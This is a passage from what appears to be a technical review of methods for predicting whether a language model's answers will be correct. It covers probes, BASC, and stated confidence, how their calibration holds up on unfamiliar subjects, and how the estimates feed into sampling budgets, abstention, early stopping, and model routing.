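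The MATH-trained probe for gpt-oss-20b failed to transfer to AIME, where it scored 0.253, worse than a random guess. The model gets 96% of MATH-500 right, so the probe probably had few failures to learn from. All of these comparisons are rough because the test set has only 90 AIME problems. AIME problems also still end in a single number. Yang and colleagues did not test agents on tasks that take hundreds of steps, where they can fail in many other ways.

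### Does a mixture of training data help?

Yang and colleagues also trained probes on TriviaQA and GSM8K together. The table shows the Brier scores on datasets outside this mixture.

| Model and training data | SimpleQA | MATH-500 | AIME | MMLU | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B, TriviaQA | 0.040 | 0.155 | 0.132 | 0.121 | 0.123 |
| Olmo-3-7B, GSM8K | 0.604 | 0.050 | 0.162 | 0.114 | 0.164 |
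| Olmo-3-7B, both | 0.040 | 0.055 | 0.113 | 0.130 | 0.114 |
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | 0.059 | 0.127 | 0.108 | 0.126 | 0.137 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 0.518 | 0.068 | 0.157 | 0.112 | 0.160 |
| Qwen3-8B, both | 0.061 | 0.138 | 0.095 | 0.142 | 0.168 |
| gpt-oss-20b, TriviaQA | 0.089 | 0.028 | 0.151 | 0.107 | 0.151 |
| gpt-oss-20b, GSM8K | 0.863 | 0.040 | 0.125 | 0.133 | 0.227 |
| gpt-oss-20b, both | 0.071 | 0.055 | 0.118 | 0.082 | 0.126 |

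The probe trained on the mixture did best on AIME for all three models. On MATH-500, it did worse than the probe trained on GSM8K alone for all three, with double the error for Qwen. On the two general exams, MMLU and GPQA, the mixed probe did better than the probes trained on those exams for gpt-oss-20b (0.082 against 0.088 on MMLU, and 0.126 against 0.146 on GPQA), but worse than either single-dataset probe for Qwen.

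Adding trivia to the GSM8K training data prevents the severe failure on SimpleQA, but so does training on trivia alone. In the full grid, none of the 18 transfers from TriviaQA did worse than a random guess, compared with 14 of 18 from SimpleQA and 6 of 18 from MATH.

The likely reason is that TriviaQA contains many questions a model nearly always gets right and many it nearly always gets wrong. To reduce its loss, a probe has to find features that separate the two groups. On GSM8K, a probe can get close to the lowest possible loss by outputting about 0.95 for every question, without learning to recognize difficult ones. Training set size probably matters too. The GPQA probes were trained on questions of varied difficulty, but only 348 of them, compared with 7,473 for TriviaQA, and 3 of their 18 transfers did worse than random.

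### Changing the temperature

A new sampling temperature is a much milder change than a new subject. Yang and colleagues tested the probes on TriviaQA, GSM8K and MMLU at half and a quarter of each model's recommended temperature. At a quarter, the probe's Brier score was higher for all nine pairs of model and dataset. The largest increase was for Olmo on TriviaQA, from 0.110 to 0.132.

Part of that increase was unavoidable because the marginal accuracies had changed. For Olmo on TriviaQA, their mean squared change was 0.011, about half the increase in the probe's score. The rest may be because making sampling less random pushes a question's accuracy towards 0 or 1, further from predictions nearer the middle. The ranking of the estimation methods stayed mostly the same.

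### Languages and datasets for BASC

Predictors that read a finished answer have more to go on than the question. Zollo and colleagues tested BASC, which learns from whether pairs of answers agree, on three kinds of shift:

- **Languages:** they divided a multilingual mathematics set, PolyMath, into two groups of languages, such as Romance and non-Romance, then trained on one group and tested on the other. Four such divisions, used in both directions, give eight experiments.
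- **Mathematics:** they trained on PolyMath and tested on GSM8K, and the reverse.
- **Question answering:** they trained on one of three sets of science and general-knowledge questions and tested on another, which gives six experiments.

The scores below are measured against correctness.

| Method | ECE, languages | ECE, mathematics | ECE, question answering | ECE, average | Brier, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
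| Token probabilities | 0.135 | 0.101 | 0.290 | 0.175 | 0.204 |
| Token probabilities with BASC's isotonic step | 0.081 | 0.140 | 0.180 | 0.134 | 0.188 |
| Regressor on agreement rates, ten responses per question | 0.113 | 0.125 | 0.194 | 0.144 | 0.186 |
| BASC, two responses per question | 0.076 | 0.095 | 0.157 | 0.110 | 0.170 |
| Agreement over 100 samples in use | 0.045 | 0.035 | 0.141 | 0.074 | 0.109 |

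BASC had the lowest ECE of the single-pass methods on every kind of shift, although its mathematical guarantee does not apply when questions come from a different distribution. In mathematics, it barely improved on raw token probabilities, with a Brier score of 0.126 compared with 0.127.

Recalibrated token probabilities had the lowest ECE of any method that doesn't use an answer key when training and test questions came from the same dataset. When the recalibration was fitted on one of the two mathematics datasets and tested on the other, they had a higher ECE than raw token probabilities (0.140 against 0.101). The isotonic curve used for recalibration records how often answers with a given token probability agreed on one dataset, and that relation changed on the other. The two datasets also differ in difficulty. For example, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B correctly answers 87% of GSM8K problems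 and 46% of PolyMath problems.

Zollo and colleagues list each model's accuracies, which can be used to check how much BASC's estimates reflect individual answers when the test dataset differs from the training dataset. A predictor that assigns every answer the model's accuracy on the training dataset has an ECE on the test dataset equal to the difference between the two accuracies.

| | ECE, mathematics | Brier, mathematics | ECE, question answering | Brier, question answering |
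|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predicting the accuracy on the training dataset (calculated) | 0.125 | 0.147 | 0.157 | 0.259 |
| Token probabilities with BASC's isotonic step | 0.140 | 0.153 | 0.180 | 0.257 |
| BASC | 0.095 | 0.126 | 0.157 | 0.244 |

On question answering, BASC was no better calibrated than a constant taken from the training dataset, and its Brier score was only slightly better. Its large advantage over raw token probabilities there comes mostly from those probabilities being far too high. Matching the constant is still a modest achievement, because the constant requires graded answers on the training dataset and BASC does not.

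### A probe that adjusts to harder facts

The linear probe that Xi and colleagues trained on graded TriviaQA answers held up much better. The table shows the probe's ECE for Qwen3-14B on three other sets of factual questions, next to the ECE of a predictor that always answered 72.9%, the model's accuracy on TriviaQA.

| Dataset | Accuracy | Always predicting 72.9% | Stated confidence | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
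| EntityQuestions | 26.7% | 0.462 | 0.529 | 0.014 |
| NQ-open | 44.0% | 0.289 | 0.436 | 0.078 |
| SimpleQA | 6.6% | 0.663 | 0.661 | 0.075 |

On EntityQuestions the probe was as well calibrated as on TriviaQA, although the model's accuracy was 46 percentage points lower. The probe also ranked the answers well, with an AUROC of 0.913. A second model, Ministral-3-8B, had a similar drop in accuracy, and its probe had an ECE of 0.043. So the probes had learned something about the state of a model that doesn't know a fact, not only how often the model succeeds at trivia.

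The probe's probabilities were accurate for factual questions but not for MATH-500 problems, though it could still rank answers to those problems by how likely they were to be correct. A hidden state that indicates a probable error when the model half-remembers a name apparently corresponds to a different success rate when it does a calculation.

Probes on middle layers, roughly 60% to 65% of the way through the network, were the most stable, while those near the output did worse on unfamiliar datasets. A layer chosen only for its accuracy on familiar questions may therefore not be the best for new subjects.

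### Do entropy labels transfer better than correctness labels?

Kossen and colleagues argued in 2024 that the choice of training label matters most on unfamiliar tasks. Their probes trained on semantic entropy detected wrong answers about as well as probes trained on correctness when the data was familiar, but did better on unfamiliar tasks for every model.

| Model and answer length | Entropy probe's advantage in AUROC on new tasks | Standard error |
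|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, short | 0.105 | 0.035 |
| Phi-3 Mini, short | 0.099 | 0.029 |
| Llama-2-70B, short | 0.079 | 0.030 |
| Llama-2-7B, short | 0.077 | 0.013 |
| Llama-3-70B, long | 0.062 | 0.019 |
| Llama-2-70B, long | 0.022 | 0.004 |

One proposed explanation for why correctness probes do worse on new subjects than probes trained on the spread among a model's own answers is that correctness probes learn shortcuts. If a model is bad at questions about sport, the probe can learn to recognize sport, which is useless on a biomedical dataset. The internal state that reflects spread may be more similar across subjects. The other proposed explanation is that correctness labels are noisier, but noise should also have hurt the correctness probes on familiar data, where the two kinds of probe performed about equally well.

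Results from Lu (2026) and from Yax and colleagues (2026) offer some indirect support. On a new subject, their predictors tracked the model's own judgement or consistency better than its accuracy, but neither study repeated the comparison between entropy and correctness labels. Xi and colleagues' probe is a counterexample to any general rule, because it learned from correctness labels and transferred very well between factual datasets.

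The advantage also applies only to ranking, because turning an entropy probe's output into a probability of being right still requires graded answers from the new subject. The paper describes the test in two different ways, first as training on one dataset and testing on the rest, and elsewhere as training on all but one and testing on the one left out. The variety of training data affects transfer, so it is somewhat unclear how to interpret the advantage.

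### When the model states the estimate

Xi and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-14B to state its probe's scores in words, again using only TriviaQA. On the three unfamiliar factual datasets, the average ECE of stated confidence fell from 0.542 to 0.113. Labelling every answer to a question with that question's average probe score lowered it further, to 0.099. The probe averages 0.056 on these datasets, so the fine-tuned model keeps most of the improvement but has about twice the probe's ECE.

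Transfer between different kinds of task is harder. Xi and colleagues report that Jang and colleagues found that calibration learned by fine-tuning on measured success rates doesn't carry over from one family of tasks to another. Question difficulty can matter even within one subject. For example, the model that Wang and colleagues fine-tuned on mathematics was underconfident on GSM8K.

Cacioli tested the trivia-trained Gemma 3 4B on 498 multiple-choice questions from MMLU. The AUROC of its stated confidence rose from 0.535 before training to 0.616 after, compared with 0.774 on new trivia questions. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, so a little over 40% of the model's ability to separate right from wrong answers carried over to MMLU. The standard error is about 0.03, so the signal is probably real but weak.

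The control experiment doesn't help much in interpreting this result. A model trained on shuffled labels had an AUROC of 0.523, but only 66 of its 498 answers were in a readable format. The accuracy of the model trained on the correct labels also rose from 54.2% to 77.4%, and it is implausible that it learned that much from 2,000 trivia questions. Cacioli suggests that the new answer format may have elicited more of what the model already knew. If so, the AUROCs before and after training were computed on quite different sets of answers.

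Calibration can worsen gradually as questions get further from the training data, as it did for the multiple-choice version of Dist2ill, which learns from an average over many sets of weights. Zhao and colleagues trained it on the elementary science questions of OpenBookQA and tested it on two other school-level science sets (ARC) and on college chemistry and physics.

| Test set | Accuracy | ECE, ordinary fine-tuning | ECE, Dist2ill | Log loss, Dist2ill |
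|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 88.2% | 0.098 | 0.026 | 0.33 |
| ARC-Easy | 84.8% | 0.108 | 0.049 | 0.40 |
| ARC-Challenge | 78.4% | 0.145 | 0.055 | 0.61 |
| College chemistry | 39.6% | 0.325 | 0.137 | 1.32 |
| College physics | 39.6% | 0.384 | 0.157 | 1.34 |

Dist2ill's ECE was less than half that of ordinary fine-tuning on all five test sets. But its probabilities carried little information about the college questions. Its log losses there were 1.32 and 1.34, barely better than the 1.39 from giving each of the four options a probability of 0.25. Ordinary fine-tuning had much worse losses, 1.91 and 2.25, because it was often confident in a wrong option.

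### Repairing a shift with a few graded answers

A shift is easy to repair if someone can grade answers from the new subject. Suppose we grade one answer to each of n questions and use the share correct, on average m, as the prediction for every question. Noise in that share adds only

m(1 − m)/n

to the expected Brier score, which is at most 0.01 for n = 25. On GSM8K, this would give gpt-oss-20b a score of about 0.03, compared with 0.853 for the SimpleQA-trained probe. So 25 graded answers are enough to remove the worst failure in the grid, though a constant prediction can't rank questions.

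Recalibration alone does not restore the ranking. When Yang and colleagues fitted an isotonic curve to Qwen3-8B's stated confidence on SimpleQA, using graded questions of the same kind, the Brier score fell from 0.467 to 0.027, but the rank correlation with measured accuracy only rose from 0.02 to 0.04. The curve adjusted for the model being wrong on nearly all SimpleQA questions, but it did not help identify which ones the model gets right.

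The graded answers have to come from the new subject, and a mix of subjects needs more than one curve. Suppose a raw score of 0.6 corresponds to an accuracy of 0.9 in arithmetic and 0.3 in chemistry. If half the questions with that score come from each subject, a single curve maps 0.6 to 0.6, which is off by 0.3 for both. Separate curves would fix this, but only if the system can tell which subject a question belongs to.

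BASC can be refitted to a new subject without an answer key, using pairs of answers to questions from that subject. In mathematics, its ECE was 0.046 when the training and test questions came from the same dataset and 0.095 when they came from different ones. On question answering, the figures were 0.119 and 0.157. Refitting roughly halves the ECE in mathematics but helps less on factual questions, where agreement between answers is a less reliable sign of correctness.

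### Label, readout or training data?

The choice of training questions has made the largest difference. Yang and colleagues found that training on TriviaQA instead of GSM8K, with the same kind of label and probe, cut the Brier score on SimpleQA by a factor of nearly nine or more for all three of their models. When Kadavath and colleagues added three tasks to the training data, the AUROC on unseen GSM8K problems rose by 0.128, more than any gain Kossen and colleagues got by changing the label.

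However, variety of subject may not be the main cause. TriviaQA is a single dataset, yet it transferred more safely than any other. The tasks Kadavath and colleagues added included arithmetic, which is close to GSM8K. A wide range of success rates in the training data and some similarity to the new questions could explain both results instead.

The choice of readout, the signal the predictor takes as input, has a smaller measured effect. Using agreement labels throughout, Zollo and colleagues got an average ECE under shift of 0.110 from hidden states and 0.134 from token probabilities. On familiar data, token probabilities did better (0.069 against 0.083), so a comparison on familiar data alone would have favoured the less robust readout.

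## How much does one pass lose against sampling, and when is that acceptable?

On questions like those it was trained on, a trained estimator can predict marginal accuracy as well as 10 or even 20 samples can. Yang and colleagues compared their question-only probes with the agreement rate among fresh samples as predictors of marginal accuracy. Across 21 combinations of model and dataset, the probe had a lower Brier score than agreement among ten samples in 13 and among 20 samples in 9. For Qwen3-8B on SimpleQA, the probe scored 0.031 and agreement among 20 samples scored 0.152. On MATH-500 sampling did better, with 0.030 for ten samples and 0.047 for the probe. The comparison favours the probes somewhat, because they were trained on graded questions of the same kind, while agreement uses no answer key.

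How much an error matters depends on the decision. The first two decisions below use an estimate from the question alone, and the next two use an estimate from one finished answer.

### Will one of k attempts succeed?

If the marginal accuracy is p, k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. The second probability is useful when there is a way to identify a correct answer, such as running tests on a program.

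Suppose p is 0.1 but the predictor outputs 0.2.

| Attempts | True chance of success | Predicted chance | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.27 |
| 16 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.16 |
| 64 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.001 |

The error peaks at six attempts and then shrinks, because the predicted and true chances of success both approach 1. It doesn't shrink if the model can never solve the question. For such a question, a predicted accuracy of 0.01 implies a 0.47 chance of success in 64 attempts, when the true chance is zero.

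Even a calibrated predictor of marginal accuracy can lead to a large overestimate of how many questions the model will solve in several attempts. Suppose half the questions have a marginal accuracy of 0 and half have 0.4, and the predictor can't tell them apart, so it outputs the average, 0.2, for all of them. The formula 1 − (1 − 0.2)^16 then predicts that the model will solve 97% of the questions within 16 attempts, but it will solve only about 50%. Training a predictor directly on success within 16 attempts would avoid this. For forecasts about a whole dataset, *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) describes fitting a distribution of accuracies to some graded samples and averaging the formula over it.

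Yang and colleagues tested the formula with their probes. The table compares the mean squared error for Qwen3-8B with the error from using the correctness of one sampled answer as p.

| Dataset and estimate of p | 1 attempt | 4 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, one sampled answer | 0.0542 | 0.0884 | 0.1251 | 0.1536 |
| MATH-500, probe | 0.0471 | 0.0417 | 0.0265 | 0.0134 |
| AIME, one sampled answer | 0.0522 | 0.0988 | 0.2307 | 0.4170 |
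| AIME, probe | 0.0578 | 0.1386 | 0.2495 | 0.2992 |

The probe's low error at 64 attempts (0.0134) partly reflects how easy the prediction is. About 17% of Qwen's individual answers on MATH-500 are wrong, but the error of 0.1536 implies that 64 attempts would solve nearly all of those questions, so always predicting success would give an error of roughly 0.02. For gpt-oss-20b, the probe and stated confidence had identical errors at 64 attempts (0.0028 on MATH-500 and 0.0584 on AIME), as they would if both predicted near-certain success on every question. Four attempts are a better test, and there the probe had less than half the error of a single outcome on MATH-500 but a larger error on AIME.

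### Dividing attempts among questions

Suppose a system has a fixed number of attempts to share among many questions and wants to solve as many as possible. After m attempts on a question, one more adds

p(1 − p)^m

to the chance of solving it, which is the probability that the first m fail and the next one succeeds. Damani, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Learning How Hard to Think*, use a greedy rule that always gives the next attempt to the question with the largest gain. The rule is optimal if the values of p are right, because each question's gain shrinks with every attempt.

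Take three questions with marginal accuracies of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.02, and six attempts.

| Marginal accuracy | Gain from 1st attempt | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Attempts received |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 2 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 4 |
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |

The expected number of solved questions is 0.96 + 0.76 = 1.72, compared with 1.51 when every question gets two attempts. If the predictor outputs 0.2 for the last question instead of 0.02, the rule gives every question two attempts and the advantage disappears.

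*Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning* (2026) points out that, for a given m, the gain is largest at p = 1/(m + 1). Small budgets therefore go mostly to questions of middling difficulty, while large budgets increasingly go to hard ones. This makes large budgets sensitive to tiny errors in predicted accuracy. After six attempts, the gain on a question with an accuracy of 0.5 falls below 0.01. An impossible question with a predicted accuracy of 0.01 then looks more attractive, and stays attractive for dozens of attempts.

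Damani and colleagues had this problem with programming tasks, half of which their model never solved. At large budgets, the greedy rule did worse than equal division. They fixed this by grouping questions by predicted accuracy and giving every question in a group the same budget. In mathematics, where the model failed every attempt on only 5% of the problems, the greedy rule matched equal division with 25–50% fewer samples once the budget reached eight per question.

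In 2026, Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison with gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500. Dividing the budget according to the probe's estimates solved more problems than dividing it equally, and using the model's stated confidence worked about as well. Using measured marginal accuracies solved the most problems at every budget. Across all three models on MATH-500 and AIME, the probe and stated confidence both often beat equal division.

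The savings depend on how much the questions differ. On ordinary chats, Damani and colleagues saved at most 10%. They saved 25–40% on a subset that, according to *Give Up to Get More* (2026), combined the lowest- and highest-variance prompts.

### Declining to answer

A system can raise the accuracy of the answers it shows by withholding those with the lowest confidence. Zollo and colleagues tested this with BASC, their predictor trained on pairs of answers, in 360 trials (ten random splits for each of 36 model-dataset pairs), withholding between 5% and 90% of the answers. BASC raised accuracy on the remaining answers more than token probabilities or stated confidence did, and stated confidence stopped helping once about 50% of answers were withheld. BASC's average confidence also stayed closer to the actual accuracy, for both the answers it kept and those it withheld.

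Sampling is still much better at this. Agreement over 100 samples had an AUROC of 0.836, compared with 0.708 for the better version of BASC. To see what that gap means, suppose 700 of 1,000 answers are right and the system withholds the 300 with the lowest confidence. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, the results are approximately:

| Confidence score | Wrong answers withheld | Wrong answers shown | Accuracy of shown answers |
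|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 90 | 210 | 70% |
| AUROC of 0.708 | 149 | 151 | 78% |
| AUROC of 0.836 | 192 | 108 | 85% |

Sampling prevents 43 more wrong answers per 1,000 questions than one pass does, but it takes 99,000 more generations, or about 2,300 for each extra wrong answer prevented. At one cent per generation, sampling is worthwhile only if showing a wrong answer costs more than about $23, so the one-pass estimate would suit a trivia game better than medical advice.

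Withholding a fixed share of answers requires only a good ranking, but many systems use a threshold, which requires accurate probabilities. In *Act or Escalate?* (2026), a model either acts on its answer, with a cost if it is wrong, or passes the decision to a person, with a labour cost. If an error costs $50 and a review costs $5, acting is cheaper when (1 − p) × 50 is less than 5, where p is the probability that the answer is right, so p must be above 0.9. Cacioli's fine-tuned Gemma model would act whenever it stated 95%, but only 77% of those answers were right, so the average loss would be about $11.50 per answer, more than twice the price of a review.

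### Stopping once an answer looks good enough

Self-Calibration trains a model to judge its own answers, and the resulting confidence scores can also determine when to stop sampling. The model generates answers one at a time until one reaches a confidence threshold, and the system returns that answer. Huang and colleagues compared this early stopping with majority voting and best-of-N (which returns the highest-scoring answer), both of which always use the full budget. All methods used an average of 16 responses per question, drawn from the trained models.

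| Model and dataset | Majority vote | Best-of-N | Early stopping, confidence from the untrained model | Early stopping, trained confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MathQA | 81.0% | 81.0% | 83.4% | 83.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, object counting | 76.0% | 69.2% | 76.8% | 76.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MathQA | 86.3% | 86.8% | 87.5% | 87.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, object counting | 70.8% | 54.0% | 64.8% | 70.8% |

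On MathQA, most of the gain comes from using confidence at all, since the untrained model's confidence was nearly as good. Training helped the DeepSeek model much more on object counting, but only enough to equal a majority vote. Early stopping exactly matched the accuracy of a confidence-weighted vote in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset, so at this budget the gains may come from choosing better among the answers rather than from stopping early.

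The weighted vote gave the clearest saving. It reached 85.0% accuracy on MathQA with Llama using 94.2% fewer samples than a majority vote. This percentage depends heavily on the target accuracy, because voting improves so slowly at large sample sizes that a small lead in accuracy can equal many extra samples. With small sample budgets, early stopping did worse than best-of-N, because it needs a low threshold to keep the average number of samples low and therefore accepts mediocre answers too soon.

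Stopping in the middle of a reasoning trace carries a different risk, which is that the model would have changed its answer if it had continued. Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026), in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, repeatedly interrupted a trace to ask for its current answer and stopped when the answers agreed. None of their 3,520 stopping rules passed all three tests they had set in advance. One rule saved 32% of the tokens, but one in nine of its stops returned an answer that the full trace later abandoned. A method that used confidence instead of agreement passed all three tests.

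### Using the estimate only to decide whether to sample more

A system can use a low-compute estimate to decide when to sample more, instead of replacing sampling entirely. *Reliability-Aware Adaptive Self-Consistency for Efficient Sampling in LLM Reasoning* (2026) introduces a two-stage method called ReASC. According to *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking* (2026), ReASC accepts the first answer only if its confidence is above a calibrated threshold. Otherwise it keeps sampling, gives confident answers more weight, and stops when the leading answer has enough support. *Learning When to Sample* (2026) similarly uses features of one reasoning trace to decide whether more are needed.

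If 60% of first answers pass the threshold and the rest get nine more samples, the average is 1 + 0.4 × 9 = 4.6 samples per question instead of ten. An estimate that is too low wastes nine samples, while one that is too high means an answer is accepted without further sampling. The threshold can therefore be strict, and the estimator only has to be reliable for the answers that pass it.

This arrangement makes sense when errors have serious consequences, or when the estimator ranks answers poorly overall but is rarely wrong at high confidence. On an unfamiliar subject, someone should first grade some of the accepted answers, because the estimator may give wrong answers high confidence. Questions that the model gets wrong every time should go to a different model or a person.

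### Choosing a model before it answers

Routing means sending each question to one of several models. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained question-only probes for five options, two small models and gpt-oss-20b at three reasoning settings. Each option answered by a majority vote over five samples. Their router picks the option with the highest

predicted chance of success − λ × average cost

where λ sets how much cost matters. On MATH, it matched the 92% accuracy of gpt-oss-20b's high setting at about 70% lower cost. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, it matched that setting's 93.3% for $1.15 instead of $1.75. On GSM8K, a small mathematics model was as accurate as the high setting at about a seventh of the cost, so always using the small model would have worked without any probe.

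Average cost is a crude measure for reasoning models because their answers vary so much in length. In *Scout Before You Route*, Milios and Pal (2026) found that the same model's answers on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench could be 11 to 121 times longer at the 90th percentile of length than at the 10th. They therefore trained linear probes to predict both success and answer length for five candidate models. The probes read the hidden states of a separate 4-billion-parameter model, which only processes the question.

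On eight of nine datasets, their router cost 9–33% less at equal accuracy than one that used the same success predictions but assumed each candidate's median length. It saved almost nothing on BigCodeBench, where solutions are short and similar in length. The savings also depend on having a cheap model that can solve many of the problems. Without the cheapest candidate, the saving on LiveCodeBench fell from 27.8% to 6.5%.

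### Agents that work in many steps

An AI agent that repairs software may take dozens of steps, and it's often hard to tell from the task description how difficult the job is. *SWE-Router* (2026) therefore lets the router read the agent's first steps, which show the file structure and error messages. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), a small model keeps updating its estimate of success as it works, and hands the task to a stronger model when that estimate justifies the cost.

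One bad routing decision can ruin a run. In *TwinRouterBench* (2026), two of three routers cut costs by more than 85% on average across four workloads. On SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks, all three cost more than not routing, because sending even one step to too weak a model fails the entire task. If a router has an independent 98% chance of choosing an adequate model at each step, about a third of 20-step runs contain at least one bad choice.

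For an agent, it is better to predict the chance that the whole task succeeds, given everything so far. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trains agents to give this estimate at every step, on the grounds that many different actions may be reasonable at any point and only the final outcome gives a clear label. Such estimates could be used to stop runs that are likely to fail, but *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) found that agents tend to overestimate their chances of success.

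### When does the training pay for itself?

BASC needs 800 generations for training if it learns its own score from two responses per training question. If a system would otherwise draw nine extra samples for every question, skipping them makes up for those 800 generations after about 89 questions (800 / 9). The other estimators in the table need more questions to make up for their training.

| Training data | Generations | Questions to break even |
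|---|---|---|
| BASC, two responses per training question | 800 | 89 |
| BASC, five responses per training question | 1,400 | 156 |
| Probe on GSM8K, 10 samples per question | 74,730 | 8,304 |
| Probe on GSM8K, 100 samples per question | 747,300 | 83,034 |

The AUROC of 0.708 above belongs to the version of BASC that needs 1,400 generations. The 800-generation version ranks answers slightly less well.

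These sums include only generations, not the work of grading answers, which the GSM8K probes need and BASC doesn't. They are a fair comparison only if the estimate leads to decisions as good as those based on sampling. If it lets through more wrong answers, as in the example of 1,000 questions above, the harm from those errors can quickly outweigh the benefit of fewer generations. On a new subject, the error rate may be much higher, and the sums don't include the work of checking for this.

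A model update may also require retraining. BASC would then need another 89 questions before it saves more computation than the retraining used. A busy system would handle those in minutes, but a probe that needs 747,300 generations might never reach that point if the model changes every month. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that, with routing, an update can also change which model is good enough for a task, and that a cheap model can cost more per accepted result than a strong one if its work needs repeated repair and review.
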